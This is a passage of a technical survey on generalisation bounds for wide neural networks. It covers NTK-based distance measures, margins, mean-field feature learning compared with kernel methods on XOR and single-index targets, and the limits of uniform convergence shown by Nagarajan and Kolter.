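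They also measured the projections on CIFAR10, for a five-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one. Apart from the top few eigenvalues, the squared projection (vᵢ · y)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ², and this persisted throughout training. If the pattern held for every eigenvalue, the distance would stop growing with n. For labels of ±1, the squared projections sum to n, and a short calculation gives

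yᵀH⁻¹y = 1/(2h²),

where h² is the average squared entry of H. If h is 1/6, the kernel value for inputs 60 degrees apart, the distance is 4.2 and the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound is 6/√n. (Marreddy and Liu state a bound of order Σλᵢ/n instead, but they drop a square root and treat as constant a factor that depends on n.) This figure is only a rough guide. The top few eigenvalues do not follow the pattern, although they contribute most to h², and the measurements used batches of 100 images, which cannot show how the distance grows over thousands.

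### True and random labels on MNIST and CIFAR10

Arora and colleagues tested their measure on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR10, using 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each. The networks had 10,000 hidden neurons, and gradient descent ran with a step size of 0.001 until the squared loss converged. On both datasets, the true labels lined up well with the top eigenvectors, whereas random labels projected nearly equally onto all the eigenvectors. As they replaced a growing fraction of the labels with random ones, the measure √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) rose, and its trend almost matched that of the test error.

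We can work out what the measure must be for fully random labels without knowing anything about the images. Each squared projection (vᵢ · y)² averages 1, so yᵀH⁻¹y averages Σ 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues sum to n/2, the sum of the diagonal of H, and under that constraint Σ 1/λᵢ is smallest when they are all equal to 1/2. It is therefore at least 2n. Substituting 2n into the bound gives

√(2 · 2n/n) = 2

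for every n. The bound is therefore vacuous for random labels on any inputs, not just on orthogonal ones. The required distance is at least √(2n), or 141 for 10,000 images, and more data makes it longer.

The same calculation shows that a little label noise makes the measure large. If a fraction p of the labels is random, the noise alone adds at least (1 − (1 − p)²) · 2n to the average of yᵀH⁻¹y. With p = 0.1, the measure is at least about 0.87, even though only 5% of the labels are wrong. With p = 0.2, it is at least 1.2. So the measure can rise and fall with the test error but be far above it, and for any fixed amount of noise it does not shrink as n grows. This happens because training to zero loss forces the weights to move far enough to fit every wrong label.

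### Functions that stay within reach

For labels without noise, Arora and colleagues identify functions whose distance has a limit that does not depend on n. If every label is yᵢ = α(β · xᵢ)ᵖ, where β is a fixed vector and p is either 1 or an even number, then

√(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3p · |α| · ‖β‖ᵖ.

The network can also learn sums of such functions, because the distance for a sum is at most the sum of the distances for its terms. With α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the limit is 3 for a linear function and 12 for a fourth power. Reducing the main term of the bound to 0.1 then takes 1,800 examples for the linear function and 28,800 for the fourth power.

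Odd powers above 1 are missing because the kernel's power series lacks them. For inputs of length 1 with inner product t, the kernel equals t/4 + t·arcsin(t)/(2π), which expands into only t and even powers of t. Adding a constant coordinate to every input, which acts as a bias for each neuron, removes this restriction.

The examples above favour the kernel because they allow very small outputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over 784 dimensions, β · x is typically ‖β‖/28 in size. For outputs of typical size 1, a linear function needs ‖β‖ = 28, so the limit on the distance becomes 84 and the sample size 1.4 million. For a square, the limit is 4,704 and the sample size 4.4 billion. These are upper limits, and real images are far from evenly spread, but they show that the sample size given by the bound can depend strongly on the input dimension even though it does not depend on width.

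### The margin γ

Ji and Telgarsky describe the difficulty of a classification task by the margin γ, which is large if a small movement of the neurons can push every example towards its correct label. More precisely, a rule assigns to each possible starting vector z a direction v(z) of length at most 1. The data have margin γ if, for some such rule and every example (x, y),

y · average over z of [ v(z) · x, counted only if z · x > 0 ] ≥ γ,

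where z is a standard Gaussian vector. The condition z · x > 0 picks out the neurons that are active on x.

A linearly separable task is the easiest case. If a unit vector u satisfies y(u · x) ≥ γ₀ for every example, the rule can move every neuron in the direction u. Half the neurons are active on each input, so the margin is at least γ₀/2.

Above Ji and Telgarsky's polylogarithmic width threshold, the numbers of examples needed for an error rate of ε are, up to constants and logarithms,

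- 1/(γ⁴ε²) for gradient descent on the whole training set, and
- 1/(γ²ε) for one pass of SGD over fresh examples.

The powers of γ come from the distances in the two proofs. The one-pass argument squares the comparator's distance from W₀, which is of order 1/γ. The uniform convergence argument squares the ball's radius, which is of order 1/γ². For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give a sample size of 10,000 for the one-pass argument and 100 million for uniform convergence.

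The gap between gradient descent and SGD is partly an artefact of the proof. Ji and Telgarsky note that a bound for smooth losses would improve 1/ε² to 1/ε for gradient descent, but with large constants. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* reports that a 2026 paper by Lei and colleagues reaches an error of order 1/(γ²n) with two-layer ReLU networks, which matches SGD. It also calls this rate almost optimal, so the dependence on the margin γ is not just a weakness of the analysis.

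### Margins for random labels and for XOR

The margin γ on a training set cannot exceed the average push over its examples, which is at most the length of (1/n)Σᵢ yᵢg(xᵢ), with the gradients taken at infinite width. When the labels are random, the cross terms cancel on average, so the squared length averages 1/(2n). By Markov's inequality, γ is then at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. Ji and Telgarsky state a smaller limit, 1/√(20n), which has the correct order, 1/√n, but their proof misapplies Markov's inequality.

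For 10,000 random labels, γ is therefore probably below 0.022. The main term of the gradient-descent bound is 1/(γ²√n) times a factor above 16. For such a γ, 1/(γ²√n) is at least √n/5, or 20, so the bound is vacuous, and it gets worse with more data. With its constants included, the SGD theorem requires at least 32/γ² examples, which is more than six times the 10,000 available.

In Ji and Telgarsky's noisy 2-XOR example, only two coordinates determine the label. They are (±1, 0) for one class and (0, ±1) for the other. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random signs, and the whole input is scaled to length 1. No linear classifier separates the classes, because each class contains pairs of opposite points, x and −x.

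Their rule depends only on the first two coordinates of a neuron's starting vector. If the first is larger in absolute value, the neuron moves along that coordinate in the direction of its sign. If the second is larger, the neuron moves along that coordinate in the direction opposite to its sign. For an input beginning (1, 0), neurons with a positive first coordinate push the output the right way and are slightly more likely to be active than those with a negative one, which push it the wrong way. This advantage is of order 1/√d, because the d − 2 noise coordinates mostly determine which neurons are active. The relevant input coordinate is also of size 1/√d after scaling, so the margin is of order 1/d. They prove that it is at least 1/(60d), and evaluating their integral directly gives about 0.23/d.

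There are 2ᵈ possible inputs, so even a training set containing all of them has a margin of order 1/ln n. For d = 20, the full set has about a million inputs and a margin of at least 0.012, whereas random labels on the same number of inputs would typically give a margin of at most 0.0007.

SGD then needs on the order of d²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and Telgarsky's bound for gradient descent is much looser here, at d⁴/ε². They point out that the SGD bound matches a lower bound of order d² by Wei and colleagues for any classifier based on the NTK, so the margin gives the right sample size for the infinitely wide kernel model. Networks that learn their own features can do better on such tasks.

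### When the labels are noisy

The margin has to hold for almost every example from the distribution. If the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes the other, no positive γ exists, and Ji and Telgarsky's theorems do not apply.

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, replaced the margin with a reference model. This is again a rule that moves each possible starting vector, now by at most R, in an infinitely wide linearised network. The task is simple if some rule with a small R predicts nearly as well as any function could, measured by logistic loss over the whole distribution. The reference model does not depend on the training set, so it cannot achieve a low loss by fitting noise in that set.

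They show that gradient descent can get within order ε of the lowest possible expected loss with about 1/ε² examples, when R and the input dimension are fixed. The part of the bound that falls with n is proportional to d^(3/2)/√n times either R or the allowed displacement, whichever is larger. With noisy labels, training must stop before the network fits all of them, which keeps the weights from moving as far as they did when Arora and colleagues' measure became vacuous. The drawback is the width required, which is of order R⁸ on easy data. On noisy data it is of order 1/ε⁸ if one knows the right radius at which to stop, and 1/ε^(40/3) if not. For ε = 0.1, the widths for noisy data are 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹³, ignoring constants.

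Ji and colleagues illustrated the role of R with two MNIST tasks. They froze the gradient features of a very wide network at initialisation and trained only the linear model on top, stopping when its distance R from the start reached about √n/2. At that distance, the test error was about 0.01 for telling 1 from 5 and about 0.08 for the harder task of telling 3 from 5.

### What one can compute, and when

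We can compute √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) from the labelled training set before training, because H has an explicit formula that doesn't require a network. For 10,000 images, H has 100 million entries, and a laptop can solve the linear system Hx = y to get H⁻¹y. For a million images, H has 10¹² entries and takes up about 8 terabytes, so an exact calculation is a major computing task.

A cheaper check can rule out a useful bound. Any displacement D that fits labels of ±1 in the linearised network satisfies D · Σᵢ yᵢg(xᵢ) = n, so

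‖D‖ ≥ n/‖Σᵢ yᵢg(xᵢ)‖.

This takes one pass through the data at the starting weights. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) proves the corresponding inequality for the whole distribution. If the right-hand side exceeds √(n/2), which is 71 for 10,000 examples, Arora and colleagues' bound is vacuous. A small value does not guarantee that the bound is informative, because the labels may still contain a pattern that makes the bound large.

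Computing yᵀH⁻¹y for subsets of increasing size also shows whether more data will tighten the bound. The distance cannot fall as examples are added, because the network must fit the new labels as well as the old ones. If the distance levels off, the bound will shrink like 1/√n. If yᵀH⁻¹y grows in proportion to n, as it does for random labels, the bound will not shrink.

One can also compute the margin on the training set in advance if one limits the neurons' total movement rather than each neuron's movement. It is then the margin of a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier that maximises the margin) with the NTK as its kernel. The square of this margin is a lower bound on the γ in Ji and Telgarsky's training theorem.

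How far the weights moved and what training loss they reached can be measured only after training. The measured distance is better to use than the kernel formula when training stopped early or the network departed from its linearisation, because the formula accounts for neither.

Ji and Telgarsky's generalisation theorems require a margin γ over the whole distribution, which cannot be calculated from a finite sample. The margin on the training set can only overestimate it, because each new example adds a condition to satisfy. If one example in a million contradicts the rest, a training set of 10,000 will probably have a large margin although the true one is zero. A finite sample also cannot establish the R of the best reference model or guarantee that λ₀ stays positive for most samples. These quantities can explain why a task is learnable from few examples, but a practitioner cannot calculate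 them to decide how many to collect.

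## Does the result hold when the network learns features?

Yes, the number of examples needed to control the generalisation gap stays independent of width even when every neuron moves far enough to change what it detects. A network learns features when training turns its neurons towards the input directions that matter for the task. This can't happen in lazy training, where each neuron keeps almost exactly its random starting direction. Outside lazy training, the earlier guarantees of a low training loss no longer apply, because they rely on near-convexity. But networks that learn features can solve some tasks with far fewer examples than lazily trained ones.

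### The same calculation with neurons that move freely

Divide the network's output by m instead of √m:

f(x) = (1/m) · Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x).

This is the mean-field scaling, a name borrowed from physics because each neuron responds only to the average of all the others. Let every neuron move a distance of at most r from its start, where r does not depend on the width m. The derivation for the per-neuron ball goes through line by line, and gives

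R(F) ≤ (1/n) · (1/m) · m · r · √n = r/√n.

The output scaling alone now cancels the number of neurons. For r = 2, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required sample size is again 3,044 at every width.

The total displacement can now be as large as r√m, which is 200 at width 10,000 and 2,000 at width 1,000,000. This doesn't weaken the bound, because the vector of output weights has length 1/√m instead of 1. The largest possible path norm of the displacement is the product of the two lengths, which is r at any width.

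The theorem for a fixed training time also holds. The loss gradient for one neuron has length at most L/m, so with an ordinary step size the neurons of a wide network would hardly move. The usual remedy is to multiply the step size by the width, η = mη₀. Each step then moves a neuron by at most η₀L, and T steps move it by at most Lτ, where τ = η₀T. With r = Lτ, the bound on the gap is the same as for the 1/√m scaling, and its main term is 2L²τ/√n. At width 10,000 with L = 1 and τ = 2, each neuron can move by up to 2, compared with 0.02 under the 1/√m scaling.

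A movement of 2 isn't always enough to learn a feature. With d = 784, a standard Gaussian weight vector has a length of about 28, and moving it by 2 turns it by at most about 4 degrees. To learn a feature that needs a larger turn, the network must either start with smaller weights or have an r of order √d. In the second case, the sample size is of order d/ε².

### What the larger movement costs

With the factor 1/m, the error of the linearisation no longer shrinks as the network widens. For a smooth activation, the error can be as large as βr²/2, where β is again the bound on how fast the activation's slope changes. For β = 1 and r = 2, the error can reach 2, which is as much as the output can change, so the linearisation may be useless.

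The proofs that SGD reaches a low loss relied on the error from curvature being small. In the one-pass argument, the bound on this error is now of order Lβr²/2. For L = β = 1 and r = 2, this is 2, which is larger than the logistic loss of 0.69 from always outputting zero.

Algorithmic stability fares better, but only for short training. Repeating the earlier calculation with the new scaling and a small enough η₀ gives

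expected gap ≤ 2L²τ · exp(Lβτ)/n.

This bound still does not depend on width, but widening the network no longer keeps the exponential factor small. With L = β = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.003 for τ = 2 and 44 for τ = 10. The main term of the uniform convergence bound is 0.04 for τ = 2 and 0.2 for τ = 10, so in this example the cruder method gives the smaller bound when training is longer.

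Lazy training is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a generalisation gap that does not depend on width. When the network learns features, there is no general guarantee that training will find good weights inside the ball, though this has been proved for particular tasks.

### XOR with d examples instead of d²

Ji and Telgarsky's noisy 2-XOR task shows what a network can gain by learning features. The first two coordinates of each input are (±1, 0) for one class and (0, ±1) for the other.

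Four kinds of neuron are enough to solve the task. Half of the neurons with positive output signs point along the first coordinate and half point against it, and those with negative output signs are split the same way on the second coordinate. Exactly a quarter of the neurons are active on any input, so if each weight vector has length c, the output is ±c/(4√(d − 1)) with the correct sign. Setting c = 4√(d − 1) makes the output ±1. No neuron has to move much further than 5√d from its Gaussian initial weights to reach this solution.

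With r = 5√d, the main term of the bound on the gap is 10√(d/n), which falls to 0.1 at about 10,000d examples. Under the linearisation at W₀, the margin on this task was about 0.23/d, so an output of ±1 requires a displacement of about 4.3d, and the same formula gives about 7,600d² examples. For d = 1,000, these figures are 10 million and 7.6 billion.

Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that the kernel really needs more data. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, supplied the missing lower bound, for the same task without scaling the inputs to length 1. They considered every predictor of the form

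Σᵢ βᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where K is the NTK with both layers trainable. For n ≤ d² examples, with probability at least 1 − 1/d⁵, every choice of the coefficients βᵢ gives an error rate above some positive constant. Their explanation is that the kernel draws on infinitely many random features and cannot concentrate on the few informative ones. Its predictor fits the training data mostly through the noise coordinates.

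For the network, they added a very small penalty on the squared weights to the logistic loss and took the global minimum. With at least four hidden neurons, its error rate is at most of order √(d/n), so order d examples are enough. (The formal theorem mentions d² examples for the network too, but its error bound implies the d given in the abstract.)

The proof uses the margin to bound the error. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the minimiser approaches the network with the largest margin among those whose weights have total norm 1. The four-neuron solution has a margin of 1/8 at that norm. An existing bound on the error is of order (input length)/(margin · √n), and the inputs have length √(d − 1), so the error is at most of order √(d/n). A wider network can copy a narrower one, so increasing the width never reduces the largest margin and never weakens the bound.

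Wei and colleagues also trained two networks, one with weight decay and one without, on 200 synthetic examples with 20 input coordinates. Both started from the same large random weights. The network with weight decay moved further from its initial weights and generalised better, while the other changed few activation patterns and stayed close to the kernel regime. Weight decay had made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, so it probably mattered here in large part because of the large initial weights and the choice of task.

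Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy version of gradient descent gets within ε of the global minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, but only for infinitely wide networks. Their method in effect restarts a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step. The theorem also requires a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU.

### Ordinary SGD on XOR

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) removes these limitations for a closely related task. Each input coordinate is randomly ±1 and the label is −x₁x₂, which gives the same arrangement of classes rotated by 45 degrees. Ordinary minibatch SGD simultaneously trains both layers of a ReLU network with mean-field scaling, using the logistic loss and fresh examples at every step.

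Let θ = 1/(log d)^C for a constant C. The theorem covers batches of at least d/θ examples, step sizes η of at most θ, and a small random initialisation. For large enough d, the expected loss becomes close to zero within C·log(d)/η steps, with a failure probability that falls faster than any power of 1/d. With the smallest batches and the largest step size, the total number of examples is d times a power of log d. This number does not depend on the width, which may be anything from 1/θ to d^C.

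Early in training, the network's output is tiny, so the loss is nearly linear in the output and the neurons develop almost independently. In many neurons, the component along the useful direction grows exponentially. This phase takes time of order log d because the random initialisation lies near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes. Standard mean-field approximations hold only for a constant time, so Glasgow could not use them.

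Once the useful components dominate, training both layers together helps. A neuron that points in a useful direction gets a larger output weight, which increases its gradient and makes it grow faster. Only a small fraction of the neurons need to point in useful directions, because this feedback amplifies them.

Glasgow calls the result near-optimal because any method that treats all rotations of the input alike needs about d examples. But the theorem does not specify the power of the logarithm, so it gives no usable sample size for d = 1,000.

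Taheri and colleagues, whose stability bounds appeared earlier, also have a result for SGD with very large steps. With a step size equal to the width m, SGD trains a network of constant width with activation σ(t) = t² to classify XOR perfectly in about log d steps, using a number of examples linear in d. The activation suits this task unusually well because the label −x₁x₂ is also quadratic. Still, the result shows that changing one training setting can take a network out of the kernel regime and reduce the number of examples it needs.

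### How far kernels get with a given number of examples

The pattern extends beyond XOR. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* what kernel methods can learn when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. Their result covers every kernel whose value stays the same when both inputs are rotated together. The NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights has this property at any depth, so adding layers doesn't help.

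If the number of examples n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ), for a whole number ℓ and any fixed δ > 0, the squared error of any such kernel method is at least that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ, up to a correction that vanishes as d grows. Kernel ridge regression (kernel regression with a penalty on the size of the function) achieves this error once n exceeds d^(ℓ+δ). The error therefore falls in steps, one each time n passes a whole power of d.

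In high dimension x₁ is nearly a standard Gaussian, so the target x₁³ splits into 3x₁, which accounts for 60% of its variance, and x₁³ − 3x₁, which accounts for the other 40% and has no linear or quadratic part. A kernel learns the linear piece once n is well above d, but it learns nothing of the cubic piece until n approaches d³. For d = 100, it makes almost no progress between a few hundred examples and nearly a million.

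A single neuron, σ(w* · x), is even harder for a kernel to learn. Unless σ is a polynomial, the kernel's error stays above a positive constant for every sample size that is a fixed power of d. But Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a one-neuron network learns this target from about d log d examples, under technical conditions on σ.

How much a network gains over a kernel by learning features depends on the target. If the target is a single ReLU neuron, the best linear function leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, and the best quadratic leaves only 3.3%. So a kernel trained on somewhat more than d² examples is nearly as good as the network for many purposes, though it never learns the function exactly.

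### Why kernels can still do well on images

Kernels match neural networks on some image tasks, which seems to conflict with these results. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) argue in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* that this happens because images vary mostly in low frequencies (the broad patches of light and dark), which also contain most of the information about the label.

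In their model, the label depends on d₀ directions out of d, and the inputs vary s times as much along those directions as along the others. The kernel's sample size then depends on an effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d/s²).

Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes slightly more than d_eff^ℓ examples. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the effective dimension is 1,024 if s = 1, 64 if s = 4 and 16 if s is at least 8. For a quadratic, d_eff² falls from about a million to 4,096 and then to 256. When s is at least 8, the kernel does as well as it would if the relevant directions were known in advance.

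Under the model, spreading the inputs more evenly should hurt kernels more than networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 60,000 FashionMNIST images by adding noise to the high frequencies of the training and test images. Without noise, a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracies. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell quickly, while the network's fell much less.

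They then replaced the low frequencies with noise instead, so that the label depended on the remaining high ones. The network's performance again fell less than the kernel's, and the same happened with a convolutional network and its kernel on CIFAR10. Learning features therefore seems to matter most when the informative directions are not the ones in which the data vary most. In their synthetic tests, the network's error also rose as the inputs became more evenly spread, though more slowly than the kernel's, and they did not explain this.

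### Weight decay that finds the relevant directions

*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that is independent of width for networks that learn features. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target depends on them only through k directions, plus noise. The output weights are of order 1/m, and SGD trains the hidden layer on T fresh examples with weight decay.

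For Gaussian inputs, the average gradient has a special form. One part is a combination of the k relevant directions, and the other is a matrix times the current weights. With enough weight decay, this matrix shrinks everything outside the relevant directions at every step, while the first part keeps feeding weight into them. After T steps of a suitable decreasing size, the part W⊥ of the weights that lies outside the relevant directions satisfies

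‖W⊥‖_F/√m ≤ order of √(d/T).

All the neurons end up close to the same k-dimensional space, whatever the width. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues then apply uniform convergence to networks confined to that space and obtain, with high probability,

gap ≤ order of √(kd/T).

The bound holds for all output weights and biases of limited size at once. The width m matters only through the mild condition that T exceeds a multiple of log(m)/d. Ignoring constants, √(kd/T) falls to 0.1 at T = 200,000 examples when k = 2 and d = 1,000.

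The bound would be independent of the width m even if the network did not find the k relevant directions. A Gaussian input has length about √d, so the calculation at the start of this section gives a bound of order r√(d/n). With a Lipschitz loss, weight decay alone guarantees only that r is at most of order √d, which gives a bound of order d/√n. The bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues has the same order when k = d. Finding the relevant directions improves the bound by a factor of √(d/k), which reduces the sample size from 100 million to 200,000 when k = 2 and d = 1,000.

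To show that the network also learns the target, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues restrict the target to an increasing or decreasing function of one direction, and train the hidden layer first and then the output layer on the same examples. The excess loss is then of order √(d/T) + 1/√m, up to logarithms. The target x₁³ meets this restriction, so a network can learn it from about d examples, whereas a kernel method needs about d³.

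The weight decay in these theorems is stronger than usual. Without it, in an experiment with 1,000 neurons and two input coordinates, the neurons did not converge to the relevant direction. The proof also depends on Gaussian inputs.

The table compares the numbers of examples, up to constants and logarithms.

| Work | Target | Kernel | Network | How the network trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Noisy 2-XOR | More than order d² | d | Global minimum of the penalised loss |
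| Glasgow | XOR of two coordinates | d² | d | Minibatch SGD on both layers |
| Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) | One neuron | No fixed power of d is enough | d | Gradient descent on one neuron |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | Increasing polynomial of degree p in one direction | A power of d that grows with p | d | SGD with weight decay, one layer at a time |

### Overfitting arrives later than the features

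Most of these results assume that training uses each example once or stops at a chosen optimum. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied what happens when training continues on the same examples for a very long time. Their network has the mean-field scaling, hidden weight vectors of fixed length 1, and output weights that all start at the same value and then change during training. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label depends on the input's component along one direction, plus noise. They train the network on the squared loss, using gradient descent with very small steps. The sample size grows in proportion to the number of weights, n = αmd, with α fixed.

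The hidden weights cannot grow here, so the complexity depends on the average size A of the output weights. An old theorem of Bartlett's bounds it by a constant times A√(d/n), with no width. To fit noise of standard deviation s, the complexity has to be at least s, so A must reach about

s√(n/d) = s√(αm),

up to a constant that depends on the activation. For s = α = 0.3 this is about 16 at width 10,000 and 164 at width 1,000,000. A network whose output weights start at 1 can't memorise the noise until they have grown that much.

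This growth is slow. Montanari and Urbani find that, in a first stage, the network learns the relevant direction in a time that does not depend on width, and the training and test errors fall together. The output weights then grow slowly for a long time while the gap between the errors stays small. At times of order m, the weights become large enough to fit the noise, so the training error goes to zero and the test error rises. The neurons also lose their alignment with the relevant direction. The network thus unlearns its features, and its test error ends up at that of a kernel method. Stopping at the end of the first stage gives the best result.

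The outcome is different if the output weights start at order √m, which amounts to the 1/√m scaling. The network quickly finds roughly the best linear approximation to the target. After that, its neurons move only in irrelevant directions, which lowers the training error but not the test error. Two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture and data can therefore generalise differently solely because their output weights start at different scales.

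These time scales come from a statistical physics method that replaces the errors on the examples with Gaussian random functions. Its predictions agree well with simulations of SGD on real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani rigorously prove a weaker result. For a bounded activation and an initialisation of fixed size, the gap at time t is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m. This bound is small only while t is well below m^(1/4). At width 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the physics method predicts overfitting at times of order 10,000.

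They conclude that larger networks start to overfit later. This holds when α = n/(md) is fixed, so a network ten times as wide also gets ten times as much data. The factor 1/√m in their bound then equals √(αd/n), so the larger sample could explain the delay equally well.

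## Are the bounds small enough to explain real networks?

The bounds are sometimes small enough, but only just. For two-layer networks trained briefly on easy tasks, Lei and Xie's bound on the generalisation gap is below 1 even with more than 100,000 neurons. If training continues until the network fits the data with a large margin, the weights move further as the number of examples grows, so the bounds hardly fall, or even rise, while the test error shrinks. On some tasks, no two-sided uniform convergence bound can be small, whichever norm it uses.

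### What a good bound would have to do

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five requirements for a bound that explains generalisation. It should be small, ideally below 1; vary with width and depth as the true generalisation gap does; rise with the proportion of random labels; apply to the unmodified network that SGD returns; and fall as fast as the true gap when the number of examples n grows. They knew of no bound that met all five.

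Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had already obtained a bound below 1 on MNIST in 2017, as had Wenda Zhou and colleagues on ImageNet in 2019. But Dziugaite and Roy's bound applies to a network with random noise in its weights, after further optimisation, and Zhou and colleagues also compressed the network.

The width-free bounds for two-layer networks apply to the original network, but they can require unusual training settings. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, the analysis by Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires a step size inversely proportional to the width. A related 2018 analysis by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang requires a step size of about 1/n^1.2 and batches of at least about √n examples, where n is the number of training examples. For 60,000 examples, that means a step size of roughly 0.000002 and batches of at least 245, ignoring constants. Since these settings must change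 with n, such a bound cannot describe the effect of adding data while keeping the settings fixed.

### More examples, more movement

Nagarajan and Kolter tested the fifth requirement on MNIST. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, using SGD with one example per step and a step size of 0.1. As in one of their earlier experiments, they stopped training once the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

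As n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43). The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Both quantities appear in the bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur and colleagues (2018). These bounds also divide by √n, but they still rose at least as fast as n^0.68.

The table shows the growth rates in three experiments, with the effect of ten times as much data in brackets.

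| Network and training | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batches of 1 | n^0.68 (× 4.8) | n^(−0.43) (× 0.37) |
| Depth 5, batches of 32 | n^(−0.23) (× 0.59) | n^(−0.44) (× 0.36) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | n^(−0.066) (× 0.86) | n^(−0.35) (× 0.45) |

The last row matters most for two-layer networks. The bounds there fall with more data, but so slowly that halving them would take about 36,000 times as much, compared with about 7 times as much to halve the test error. This experiment included the 2019 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, without its separate √(m/n) term.

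With fixed output weights, the bound for the ball is proportional to B/√n. If B grows as n^0.4, the bound falls only as n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

Nagarajan and Kolter ruled out several easy explanations. The distance still grew, as about n^0.35, when they trained with the squared loss to a fixed value, so the cross-entropy loss can't be the only cause, although it keeps pushing the weights outwards after the network fits the data. The bounds also still rose, as n^0.48, when they used the median margin instead of a margin of 10, even though this choice counts half of the training images as errors.

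Moving the centre of the ball would not help much. Two networks trained from the same starting weights on independent datasets also ended further apart as n increased, and any ball that contains both must have a radius of at least half the distance between them. The distance grew with n even between two runs on the same examples in a different order.

That last result suggests that noise in the SGD steps causes much of the movement. The comparator argument for convex losses supports this, since its bound on the radius contains the term ηL√T. One pass with batches of 1 takes T = n steps, so at a fixed step size η this term grows as √n. With batches of 32 it is about 5.7 times smaller. The term is only an upper limit, and a deep network's loss isn't convex, but the measurements are consistent with this effect of batch size. At n = 16,384, changing the batch size alone changed the bounds by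 about two orders of magnitude. The smallest batches gave the largest bounds but slightly lower test error.

Many proofs use a step size of 1/√n, which would keep ηL√T constant. The experiments kept the step size at 0.1, as someone might do if they collected more data and changed nothing else.

### A classifier that fails when the noise is flipped

Growing norms might only mean that nobody has found the right norm. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore constructed a task on which every norm fails.

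Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part, z, consists of D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. A linear classifier h starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each of the n training examples to increase y·h(x). Its final weights are 2nu on the signal part and Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ on the noise part.

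The classifier has learned the signal's direction, but it has also stored the noise of every training example. For D = 1,024n, the table shows how this affects y·h(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
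| Training example with z replaced by −z | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

On a training example, the stored noise matches the example's own noise, whose squared length is about 32. On a new example, the stored noise is nearly orthogonal to the example's noise z, so the signal determines the prediction and the error rate is about 3 in 100,000. If we flip the sign of the noise in the training examples but keep their labels, the stored noise outweighs the signal and the classifier misclassifies all of them.

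### Why a smaller class does not help

A uniform convergence guarantee may fail on some datasets, as long as their total probability is at most δ. On all other datasets, which we call good, it must hold for every function in the class. We can make the bound as small as possible by restricting the class to the functions that training returns on good datasets. If we removed any of these, the guarantee would no longer cover the function that training returns on some good dataset.

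Let S be a random training set, h the classifier trained on it, and S′ the set obtained by flipping the sign of the noise in S. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S. Each is good with probability at least 1 − δ, so both are good with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least 1/2 if δ ≤ 1/4. With probability close to 1, h also has an expected error of at most a tiny ε and misclassifies all of S′. At least one S must therefore meet all these conditions.

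For that S, h belongs to the class because S is good, and the bound must hold for h on S′ because S′ is good. The expected error of h is at most ε and its error on S′ is 1, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for every ε, provided D exceeds n by a large enough logarithmic factor. The bound is therefore vacuous even if every function in the class has an expected error below ε.

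The true generalisation gap compares how h does on new data with how it does on S, its own training set. Uniform convergence also requires h to do about as well on S′ as on new data. Although h does badly on S′, we can't discard S′ as an unlucky draw, because it is an ordinary training set for the classifier trained on it.

The bounds derived from Rademacher complexity limit only how far the expected loss can exceed the training loss, whereas this argument is about how far the training loss can exceed the expected loss. Replacing a loss ℓ with 1 − ℓ swaps the two directions without changing the complexity, because the random signs are symmetric. Any bound based on Rademacher complexity therefore holds in both directions, and the example applies to it. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the same is true of PAC-Bayesian bounds, a family of bounds for randomised predictors. Their argument also covers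 bounds that give each function its own value, so measuring the radius after training doesn't avoid the problem.

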